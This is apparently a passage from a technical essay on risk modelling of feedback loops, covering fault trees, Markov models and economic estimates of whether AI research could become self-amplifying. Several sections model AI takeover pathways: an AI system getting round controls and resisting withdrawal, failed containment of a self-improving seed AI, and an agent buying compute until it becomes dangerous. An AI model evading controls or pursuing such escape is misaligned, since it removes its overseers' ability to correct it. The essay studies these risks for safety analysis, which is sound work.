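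In the model with k = 1.2, suppose the danger is that x rises above 10, which first happens in round 5. If something stops revenue from buying compute for round 3 only, x falls to 1 in that round, then climbs again and passes 10 in round 7. (A real company would keep most of its existing capability, so the delay would be shorter.) If revenue can never buy compute, x stays at 1.

x starts at 1 and passes 10 after four consecutive uninterrupted turns. Each minimal sufficient condition is therefore a run of four such turns (those leading into rounds 2 to 5, 3 to 6, 4 to 7 and so on) combined with the standing fact that revenue can buy compute. Whether a single turn is necessary depends on the deadline in the outcome's definition.

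| Outcome | Turns that are each necessary |
|---|---|
| x passes 10 by round 5 | those into rounds 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| by round 6 | those into rounds 3, 4 and 5 |
| by round 7 | those into rounds 4 and 5 |
| by round 8 | the one into round 5 |
| by round 9 or any later round | none |

The standing link from revenue to compute is part of every run of four turns, whatever the deadline, but no single turn is part of every run once the deadline allows two separate runs. Mackie describes exposure to the yellow fever virus in the same way as the link. Exposure is not sufficient for the disease, because some people are immune, but it is part of every sufficient condition and is therefore necessary.

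A defender of Mackie can object that the argument is aimed at a requirement that is not in the INUS definition. A cause has to be a non-redundant part of some sufficient condition, and each turn is a non-redundant part of its run. Mackie considers a crime committed by Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other gang members to commit it if they had not acted. He still counts their actions as a cause because these actions belong to the only minimal sufficient condition that was actually present, which makes them "necessary *post factum*". Similarly, when x passes 10 in round 5, only the first run of turns is complete, so each turn in it helped to cause the outcome, even if later turns would eventually have produced the same outcome.

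This objection refutes the claim that INUS analysis cannot treat the turns of a loop as causes, but the argument still makes a point about prevention. The turn into round 3 and the link from revenue to compute both count as causes of what happened in round 5, but interrupting the turn only delays the outcome by two rounds, while removing the link prevents it altogether. An analyst who only asks what caused a past event may miss this difference. To find it, the analyst has to compare all the minimal sufficient conditions and see what they share. In discussing the Bhopal chemical disaster, Leveson similarly distinguishes triggers that other triggers could have replaced from conditions that persisted. Doctors treating a head injury also act on a link when they give mannitol, a drug that draws fluid out of the swollen brain, so that damage no longer leads to more swelling.

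A link can also have substitutes. If revenue could not buy compute, investors might pay for it, in which case the link from revenue to compute is not part of every sufficient condition. Both routes include the later link from compute to capability, so a limit on the compute used for training would affect both, while a limit on revenue might achieve very little.

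## Fitting a feedback loop into a tree

An analyst can draw the loop of capability, revenue and compute without a cycle by replacing each variable with dated copies, a technique called unrolling. Capability in 2027 affects revenue in 2028, which affects compute in 2029, which affects capability in 2030. Every arrow points to a later year, so no path returns to its start.

Unrolling is the strongest reply to the claim that fault trees cannot represent loops. If a process moves in steps, has a finite number of possible states, and its state at each step depends only on the previous state and on chance events in between, an analyst can express "the danger has occurred by step 20" as a combination of those chance events, which is a fault tree. A balancing loop may also need NOT gates, because more of one thing then means less of the next. If two events affect each other within a single step,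 the analyst still has to break that smaller loop, as with power and water.

A fault tree can therefore give the right probability for a loop over a fixed number of steps. But unrolling the loop takes work, and treating the whole loop as a single event is quicker.

### The whole loop as one event

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree for a scenario centred on a reinforcing loop. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each improved version builds a better one, a process known as takeoff, until one is far more intelligent than humans in every respect and causes a global catastrophe.

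The fault tree's top event requires six conditions. Superintelligence through takeoff must be possible, someone must create a seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting unsafely.

Self-improvement appears in the tree twice, first as the yes-or-no condition that takeoff can produce superintelligence and again as "takeoff limits fail", an event beneath the failure of containment. Barrett and Baum divide this event into hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, and soft takeoff, which is slow enough that they can. Each kind can happen through more hardware, better hardware or better software, which makes six basic events. Each basic event covers an entire run of self-improvement, and the tree has no events for the individual rounds.

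This treatment does preserve one important consequence of the loop's speed. Barrett and Baum connect one possible remedy, enhancing human abilities, only to the three soft-takeoff events, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a hard takeoff. But the analyst has to supply the speed, which depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and the tree does not include that quantity. Barrett and Baum leave the probabilities to later work.

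Compressing a process into single events can also hide how its stages combine. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they explain that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. If each failure independently had a probability of 0.5, the combined probability would be 0.75 under the first version and 0.25 under the second.

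Engineers have used a similar shortcut. Roycroft (2008), in *Computer Aided Method for System Safety and Reliability Assessments*, reports that reliability engineers normally built one model of the system and another of its feedback loops, then combined the two as well as their experience allowed. This shortcut is reasonable if the second model gives an accurate probability for the loop and the combined model includes every way the loop affects the rest of the system.

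In the small tree for losing control of an AI system, the routes matter because the loop affects both event A (the system can get round the controls, probability 0.2) and event C (nobody can withdraw it by hand, probability 0.5). Suppose the loop takes off with probability 0.2. If it does, A has probability 0.8 and C has probability 0.9. If it doesn't, they have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4. A and C still have overall probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, but they now occur together with probability 0.16 instead of 0.1. With event B at 0.3, the AND gate gives 0.048 instead of 0.03. An analyst can model this correctly with a single event for the loop, as long as that event feeds both A and C.

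### Unrolling a growing stock

Suppose an AI agent earns money with the computing power it controls and spends the money on more. Its computing power is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates. The numbers in this example are invented. Each cycle succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A successful cycle multiplies the stock by 1.2, and an unsuccessful one leaves it unchanged. The agent becomes dangerous when the stock reaches ten times its starting size. That takes thirteen successful cycles, because twelve multiply the stock by 8.9 and thirteen by 10.7.

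An analyst used to listing the things that must go wrong might list thirteen successful cycles and join them with an AND gate, which gives a probability of 0.9^13, or 0.25. This is correct if the agent has exactly thirteen cycles. If it has twenty, the AND gate is wrong because it treats a failed cycle as the end of the process, when a failure only delays the agent. The agent can fail in seven cycles and still reach the threshold, so the probability is over 0.99.

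| Cycles available | Probability of danger, growth 1.2 | Probability of danger, growth 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| 25 | above 0.9999 | 0.07 |
| 30 | above 0.9999 | 0.93 |

The correct tree for twenty cycles uses a voting gate, whose output event occurs if at least a chosen number of its input events occur. Here, that number is thirteen out of twenty. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) uses a voting gate for an automated car in which three parallel systems each plan a path and a voter compares the paths. The voter fails if two of its three inputs are faulty.

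A tree unrolled for twelve cycles has no cut sets, because even twelve successes leave the stock below the threshold. The probability of the event within twelve cycles is therefore correctly zero. Reading that zero as "this cannot happen" would be a serious error, since four more cycles raise the probability to 0.93.

The growth factor matters just as much. If the stock grows by a factor of 1.1 per successful cycle, it needs 25 successes, so the danger is impossible within twenty cycles and likely within thirty. The twenty-cycle tree takes the growth estimate as given, but that estimate determines whether the analyst should report a probability of 0.9996 or zero.

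### Models that keep track of time and state

The voting gate works because only the number of successes matters. If each failed cycle instead undid one success, the order would matter too, and a static fault tree has no gate for order. Thirteen successes followed by seven failures would take the stock past the threshold before it fell back, but if the seven failures came first, the stock would peak at three times its starting size, well short of the threshold of ten times.

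According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s to combine the abilities of Markov models with the "look and feel" of fault trees. Dynamic fault trees have extra gates, such as the priority-AND gate, which fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right, and the spare gate, which represents backups. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a motorbike with one spare wheel that can replace either wheel but not both, and is more likely to fail once in use.

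A fault tree can represent feedback with a gate called a functional dependency, which makes one failure trigger others. Ghadhab and colleagues show three parts of a control system connected in a ring. If one part fails, the next receives faulty input and fails too, and so on round the ring. The diagram remains acyclic because each dependency gate is connected separately to the triggering event and the triggered one, so no line runs directly between the two events.

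Dynamic fault trees can therefore represent failures that spread in a circle, such as between two safeguards that rely on each other. They also make the starting state explicit, since every component starts out working unless the analyst marks it as already failed. But Junges and colleagues' version leaves out repairs, so each failure happens at most once and is permanent. An analyst would thus still have to draw a separate event for every cycle to represent the growing stock.

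The extra gates also create ambiguity. Suppose gate Z fails only if X fails no later than B, and B's failure makes X fail. Z then fails if B's failure propagates to X first, but can never fail if it propagates to Z first. Junges and colleagues compare five interpretations of dynamic fault trees and find that they differ on cases like this, so two programs can give different probabilities for the same diagram.

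A Markov model represents the states of a system and the probabilities of moving between them. Its main requirement is that the system's future depends only on its present state, not on how it got there (Andrews and Tolo, *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*). The basic version also requires the probability of each move to stay constant over time.

The growing stock needs only fourteen states, for zero to thirteen successes. In each cycle, the agent moves up one state with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. The model is the same size for twenty cycles as for two hundred.

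The Markov model can also include real feedback, because the chance of a move may depend on the current state. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time until its stock has doubled, which takes four successes, and nine times in ten after that, so that the stock affects its own chance of growing. The average time to danger rises from 14.4 cycles to 18, and the probability of danger within twenty cycles falls from 0.9996 to 0.81. Adding this feedback to the Markov model means changing the probabilities for four states. The cycles in the unrolled tree, however, are no longer independent, since the chance of success in cycle 6 depends on how many of the first five succeeded.

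Markov models become unwieldy when a system has many parts. Twenty components, each either working or failed, have more than a million possible combinations. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) identifies this exponential growth and the loss of proper cut sets as general weaknesses of converting fault trees into such models. Software can sometimes limit the growth. Ghadhab and colleagues simplified their trees before converting them into Markov models, and analysed trees with up to 300 elements in minutes.

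Dynamic Bayesian networks are another way to limit the size. A Bayesian network is an acyclic diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a standard network cannot directly represent recursive feedback without an extension. The dynamic version is one such extension. The analyst writes down only one turn of the loop, describing the variables at one time and their effects on the variables at the next, and software unrolls the loop for as many turns as necessary.

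The variables can have more than two values. Suppose capability, revenue and compute each have fourteen levels. A Markov model of all three has 2,744 states, and its full transition table has about 7.5 million entries. If each quantity depends only on its own previous level and the previous level of one other, a dynamic Bayesian network needs three tables with 2,744 entries each. Analysts can also start from a fault tree, since *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) cites a program, Radyban, that converts dynamic fault trees into dynamic Bayesian networks.

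John Andrews and Silvia Tolo at the University of Nottingham have developed a method that keeps the fault tree and models only the difficult parts separately. In *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, they observe that dynamic fault trees often rely on a "super-event". The analyst solves one branch with a small Markov model, then puts the result back into the tree as a single event. This works only if the branch is independent of everything else. If two dependent events are on opposite sides of the tree, the smallest branch that contains both may be the whole tree.

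D2T2 avoids this by modelling only the dependent events, wherever they are in the tree. The model can be a Markov model or a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events happen. The method then works through the combinations of events that lead to the top event, taking the joint probability of the dependent events from the small model. In the AI example, D2T2 would model the loop separately and use the resulting joint probability of A and C, 0.16, instead of 0.2 × 0.5.

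Andrews and Tolo demonstrate the method on a cooling system with two pumps that share a load. Each pump has a failure rate of 0.00002 per hour while both work, but if one fails, the other takes the full load and its failure rate rises to 0.005 per hour. Repairs take 24 hours on average, so the second pump has about an 11% chance of failing before engineers repair the first, compared with 0.05% if the extra load had no effect. The small model can include repairs that return the pumps to an earlier state, so it can contain cycles even though the fault tree around it does not. For the AI loop, this method is a more careful version of the single-event treatment, and the analyst still has to build a good model of the loop.

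### What unrolling costs

The most obvious drawback of the unrolled model is its size, although how much this matters depends on how the analyst does the calculation. Any thirteen of the twenty cycles are enough for danger, so the tree has 77,520 minimal cut sets, too many for anyone to learn much from reading the list.

Common approximations also become inaccurate. Many programs estimate the top event's probability with a formula that treats the cut sets as independent, which usually works because component failures are rare. Here, the events are likely and the cut sets overlap heavily. With fourteen cycles available, the formula gives 0.98, but the correct answer is 0.58.

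An exact calculation is still easy in this case. The Nottingham method uses binary decision diagrams, which consider one event at a time and branch according to whether it occurs. The diagram for the twenty cycles needs only 104 branching points, because the stock depends only on the number of successes so far and branches with the same number can merge. If the stock's growth also depended on which cycles had succeeded, far fewer branches could merge.

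Unrolling also requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that models with dated variables or explicit feedback between attackers and defenders are feasible but add many parameters and much uncertainty. They note that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. By the same count, twenty cycles with one parameter each have 190. In most current AI risk models, parameters are assumed to be independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. They suggest instead keeping the model static and updating it often, but report doubts about whether the field has the resources to keep up.

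A fault tree also loses information by reducing quantities to yes or no. In the twenty-cycle tree, a stock that ends at 8.9 times its starting size counts as safe, just like one that never grew. Each cycle also has only two outcomes. If a cycle could produce growth of 10% or 20%, the analyst would need at least one more event per cycle, and a simple vote would no longer work because some successes would count for more than others. System dynamics avoids this by modelling the accumulation directly.

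The most misleading effect of unrolling the loop is that one lasting link becomes many separate events. The agent's ability to turn money into computing power is a single fact, but it appears twenty times in the unrolled tree. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the link works in every cycle, and with probability 0.1 it never works. Each cycle considered alone still succeeds with probability 0.9, but the probability of danger is now 0.9, whether the agent has thirteen cycles or twenty. The figures of 0.25 and 0.9996 both depended on the assumption that each cycle succeeds or fails independently of the others.

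It also affects decisions about prevention. Andrews and Tolo describe a standard measure of an event's importance, which is the difference between the top event's probability when the event is certain and when it is impossible. For any one of the twenty cycles, this difference is about 0.0014, so an analyst who ranked the twenty events this way might conclude that none of them was worth preventing and overlook the link behind them all.

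The analyst can fix this problem by adding the link as one basic event that every cycle requires. In a dynamic Bayesian network, a variable for the strength of the link can affect every time step, which also lets the analyst update the forecast from the cycles observed so far. Suppose the success rate per cycle is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If the first three cycles succeed, the probability that the rate is 0.9 rises to 0.85, and the forecast probability of success in each later cycle rises too.

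### When unrolling is good enough

Some loops have a natural end. In Roycroft's work, for example, feedback means a failure sends the process back to the beginning to try another path. If a generator gets three attempts to start and each fails with probability 0.2 for independent reasons, all three fail with probability 0.008. An unrolled tree suits this loop well because the operating procedure sets the number of attempts, and the analyst can add a dead battery as one event that makes all three fail.

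If a loop has no natural end, the analyst can test the unrolled model by changing the choices that went into it and checking whether the answer would still lead to the same decision:

- **Double the number of cycles**, unless the decision itself has a deadline. The twelve-cycle tree fails, because the probability goes from zero to almost one. The twenty-cycle tree passes.
- **Halve the length of a cycle.** Each success then multiplies the stock by about 1.095, and the danger takes 26 successes. If each shorter cycle also succeeds with probability 0.9, the answer for the original thirteen cycles falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while the answer for twenty stays above 0.99.
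- **Vary the growth factor and the danger threshold** across their plausible ranges. The twenty-cycle tree fails if growth of 1.1 is a serious possibility.
- **Remove each lasting link.** If the analyst cannot do this by changing one event, the tree is unsuitable for comparing ways to prevent the danger.

A model that passes all four is good enough for estimating whether the danger will occur by a given date. A failure on the growth factor is the hardest to fix by unrolling further. With forty cycles, the danger is almost certain to occur whether the factor is 1.1 or 1.2, but it occurs after about 28 cycles on average at 1.1 and about 14 at 1.2.

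## When AI research speeds up AI research: measuring the strength of a loop

An analyst who unrolls a loop must specify how much each cycle adds to the next, using a figure from outside the fault tree. The usual measure is loop gain, the factor by which one cycle multiplies a small change.

In the earlier model of capability and compute, both links had strength k, so the loop gain is k × k. The process settled when k was 0.5 (a gain of 0.25) and grew without limit when k was 1.2 (a gain of 1.44). The boundary between the two is a gain of 1. Below it, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of an outside push by 1/(1 − gain).

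That model measured capability and compute in the same arbitrary units. Real quantities are easier to handle as percentage changes, using elasticities. The elasticity of revenue to capability is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. If that elasticity is 2, and a 1% rise in revenue later raises capability by 0.3%, then a 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. The loop gain is the product of the elasticities along the loop.

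### The AI research loop

Economists have applied this method to the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power.

Efficiency affects its own growth by two routes. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers to find further improvements. Let s be the elasticity along the direct route, from existing efficiency to the yearly improvement in efficiency. The route through AI has two links: c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and d is the elasticity of the yearly improvement to capability. Cunningham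 and colleagues multiply along each route and add the results, which gives the condition

s + (c × d) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement in efficiency divided by its existing level. If efficiency and the yearly improvement both rise by one per cent, the growth rate stays the same. If the improvement rises by more, growth speeds up without the company adding staff or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Below the threshold, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls unless other inputs keep increasing.

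Suppose, using invented numbers, that s = 0.2, c = 2 and d = 0.3. The total is 0.2 + (2 × 0.3) = 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and d rises to 0.5, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and the compute used for experiments into one quantity, research effort. The link d then splits into two: capability raises research effort with elasticity e, and research effort raises the yearly improvement with elasticity a. The condition becomes s + (a × e × c) > 1. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s (which is positive as long as s is below 1) gives

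a/(1 − s) × e × c > 1

The first term, a/(1 − s), is the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency would eventually be higher if research effort were permanently one per cent higher, after allowing for ideas becoming harder or easier to find. The whole product is the loop gain, which is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually feeds back from an extra one per cent of efficiency.

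### Estimating the gain

Cunningham and colleagues then assign values to the three terms. If growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models from the research organisation Epoch AI. Among past models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 15 more points on the index. This makes c about 6.5 in the formula's units, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

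The condition is now 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e must exceed 0.15, which means one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining if switching to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues get a rough figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored 16 points lower. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity. If 16 points brought a fourfold increase, each point brought about 9% (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087). The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. For the loop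 gain to reach 1, the same 16 points would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation", and every input is weak. The fourfold gain comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only human tasks, while research effort includes compute too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and got estimates between 1.4 and 2. With a twofold gain, the loop gain would be only 0.28.

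However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The gain per point over the last four would then be about 17%, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 is still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

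The return to research is no firmer. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Other estimates differ widely, and they change the answer:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop gain with a fourfold productivity gain | With a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
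| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The table assumes that research effort triples each year. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model, and combined with a fourfold increase in productivity, it puts the loop's gain above 1. The conclusion that the gain is below 1 is reasonable, but it depends on which published estimate one accepts.

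The figure of 6.5 for c assumes that better algorithms and extra compute are interchangeable, which may be false. Rescaling the index would change c, but not the product of c and the productivity gain per point. If Epoch AI halved every score, c would fall to 3.25, but each point would represent twice the gain.

Another way of estimating e gives some support to the low figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, e equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI agents, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. This number measures how far a better AI system can substitute for more copies of it. Even at 0.3, agents would have to use about half of the research budget for e to reach 0.15. The actual share is probably still much smaller, but companies don't publish it, and the range from 0.15 to 0.3 is based on work from 2023.

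### What the developers report

AI developers have published several signs that AI is doing more of their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, collects some of them. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

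Cunningham and colleagues give more figures. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

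None of these figures is a loop gain. To calculate one, an analyst needs to know how much faster research goes when the AI improves by a given amount. The share of work done by AI is weak evidence of that speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It could go faster if the AI also did useful work that people would never have had time to do. Lines of code are even weaker evidence, since a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

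The figures are some evidence that the gain is rising. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the same breakdown, which would replace the guess that research effort triples each year.

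### Adding the loop through revenue and compute

The calculation so far holds compute fixed, but better AI also brings in money, which buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include two further routes:

- Capability brings in money, which buys compute for training and also data, and these raise capability.
- Capability brings in money, which buys compute for experiments and for running AI agents. These speed up the search for better algorithms, which raise capability.

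The gains of these routes add to the gain of the research loop, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Suppose each point on the capability index increases a company's budget by 8%, an invented figure. If its training compute eventually grows in proportion to its budget, the route through training compute has a gain of 0.08 × 6.5 = 0.52. This loop and the research loop, with its gain of 0.56, would each fade on their own, but their combined gain of 1.08 is enough for growth to accelerate, even without counting data or research compute.

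Nobody has estimated this total. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of what the companies spend. The loop therefore depends on investors giving more money to companies with more capable systems, rather than the same amount whatever the systems can do.

The loops also run at very different speeds. Better AI agents can start work almost as soon as they exist, whereas new chips and data centres take years. A total of 1.08 therefore means that growth would eventually accelerate, but does not indicate how soon.

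### Why fast progress may not be self-amplifying

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, however few people have it so far. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

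reproduction number = (gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The gain is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if the company could use it fully. Some of that benefit never reaches the next system, perhaps because reviewers reject the AI's work or because the company lacks the compute to test it. Hardening is how much less productive research becomes as the easier discoveries run out.

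Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain reaches the next system, and research becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive systems. If the company gets better at using the AI's work, so that 80% of the gain reaches the next system, the number rises to 2.4/2 = 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable.

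Burtsev measures capability by proportional cuts in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. On that scale, faster progress means a higher percentage growth rate, so his threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. He adds that the size of a company's staff and budget does not affect the reproduction number. Doubling both may double the rate at which the company gains capability, but because each advance makes the remaining research harder, the difficulty also rises twice as fast. A rich company could therefore make very fast progress with a number of 0.5 while a poorer one makes slow progress with a number of 1.2, and the slope of a benchmark chart would not show which has the higher number.

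The delay round the loop determines how quickly amplification becomes visible. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small improvement's effect grows by at most about 20% per trip round the loop, however much extra is spent on research. That is at most 44% a year if a trip takes six months, but less than 10% a year if it takes two years, which would be hard to notice amid ordinary progress.

Burtsev also simulates several strengths of feedback. In his baseline case, which has no feedback, AI reaches broad human-level competence after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that.

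| Strength of feedback | Reproduction number | Years to broad competence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 15 | above 1 until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these strengths to illustrate different cases, so the dates are not forecasts. But a loop can matter even if it never amplifies anything. The one in the second row brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The loop in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also matters, since its gain of 0.56 would eventually multiply the effect of any outside push by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

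In all these simulations, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, because Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a limit and that research becomes much harder near it. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

### Two laboratories below the threshold

Laboratories learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using each other's models. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain of 0.6, so that an improvement worth 1 unit leads to another 0.6 units in the same laboratory one cycle later. It also leads to 0.5 units in the other laboratory.

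If the two laboratories had no contact, an improvement of 1 unit in either would fade to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22. With contact, an improvement of 1 unit in the first laboratory becomes 0.6 there and 0.5 in the second, a total of 1.1. In the next cycle, the first laboratory has 0.6 × 0.6 from its own work plus 0.5 × 0.5 from the other's, or 0.61. The second has 0.60, so the total is 1.21.

| Cycle | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total | Total without contact |
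|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 0.01 |

The pair has a gain of 1.1, although each laboratory's own gain is 0.6. For larger groups, Burtsev puts the gains into a matrix and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole pattern eventually grows in each cycle. Cunningham and colleagues use the same test for linked loops and take it from a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues on feedback in innovation networks.

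For two laboratories, a shortcut is to compare the product of the cross gains with the product of the amounts by which each laboratory alone falls short of the threshold. Each is 0.4 short, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The cross gains give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is larger, so the pair is above the threshold.

A fault tree for "AI research becomes self-amplifying" might have an OR gate with one event per laboratory, "this laboratory's gain exceeds 1". Both events are false, so the tree gives a probability of zero. It leaves out the cross gains because they belong to neither laboratory. An analyst who noticed the problem could add the event "the pair's gain exceeds 1", but would first have to calculate that gain with the matrix. Adding "the cross gains are high" would not be enough, because the level they must reach depends on the laboratories' own gains.

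The same problem could affect regulators who assess one company at a time. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories share their advances freely and each is below the threshold. Their AI goes from broad competence to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In another simulation, the laboratories share little and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. The same step then takes 6.1 years. These numbers again come from invented gains, and no one has measured how much a real laboratory benefits from its rivals' advances.

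### Diminishing returns, compute and scale

The oldest objection to a runaway loop is that ideas get harder to find. In many fields, including drug development and computer hardware, companies have needed far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. AI agents may run out of ideas sooner than human researchers do. METR had an agent look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found some cheaply, but its progress almost stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed. The agent's results came from a single run.

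Chan and colleagues reply with estimates of the return to research in AI itself. They consider a future in which AI does all the research and better algorithms expand this workforce in proportion. The last two terms in the loop gain then multiply to 1, so the gain equals the return to research. Estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. From the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

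The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below the threshold. The central estimates may be too high, because computing power was growing quickly in the same years and may account for some of the progress. They could also be too low, since most of them exclude improvements made after a model's initial training. The evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible but does not establish that it would happen.

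Another objection is that research also needs compute, so adding AI researchers would help little if there weren't enough chips for their experiments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some results from much smaller experiments, and that AI might improve those predictions. It is unknown whether AI can improve them enough.

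Some better algorithms also show their full benefit only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute is 10 and efficiency rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If efficiency then rises to 20, capability stays at 100 until the company gets more compute. The link from efficiency to capability, 6.5 in the calibration, would have fallen to zero. As a possible reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute made them worth finding. With fixed compute, researchers might look for different ones.

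A loop can also weaken because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts with equal costs, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Even if that part became free, the total would fall by only half. Growth therefore speeds up only briefly unless AI starts to improve the other part too. In reply, Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues, who find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody knows which tasks will stay hard to automate.

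### Whether growth could run away

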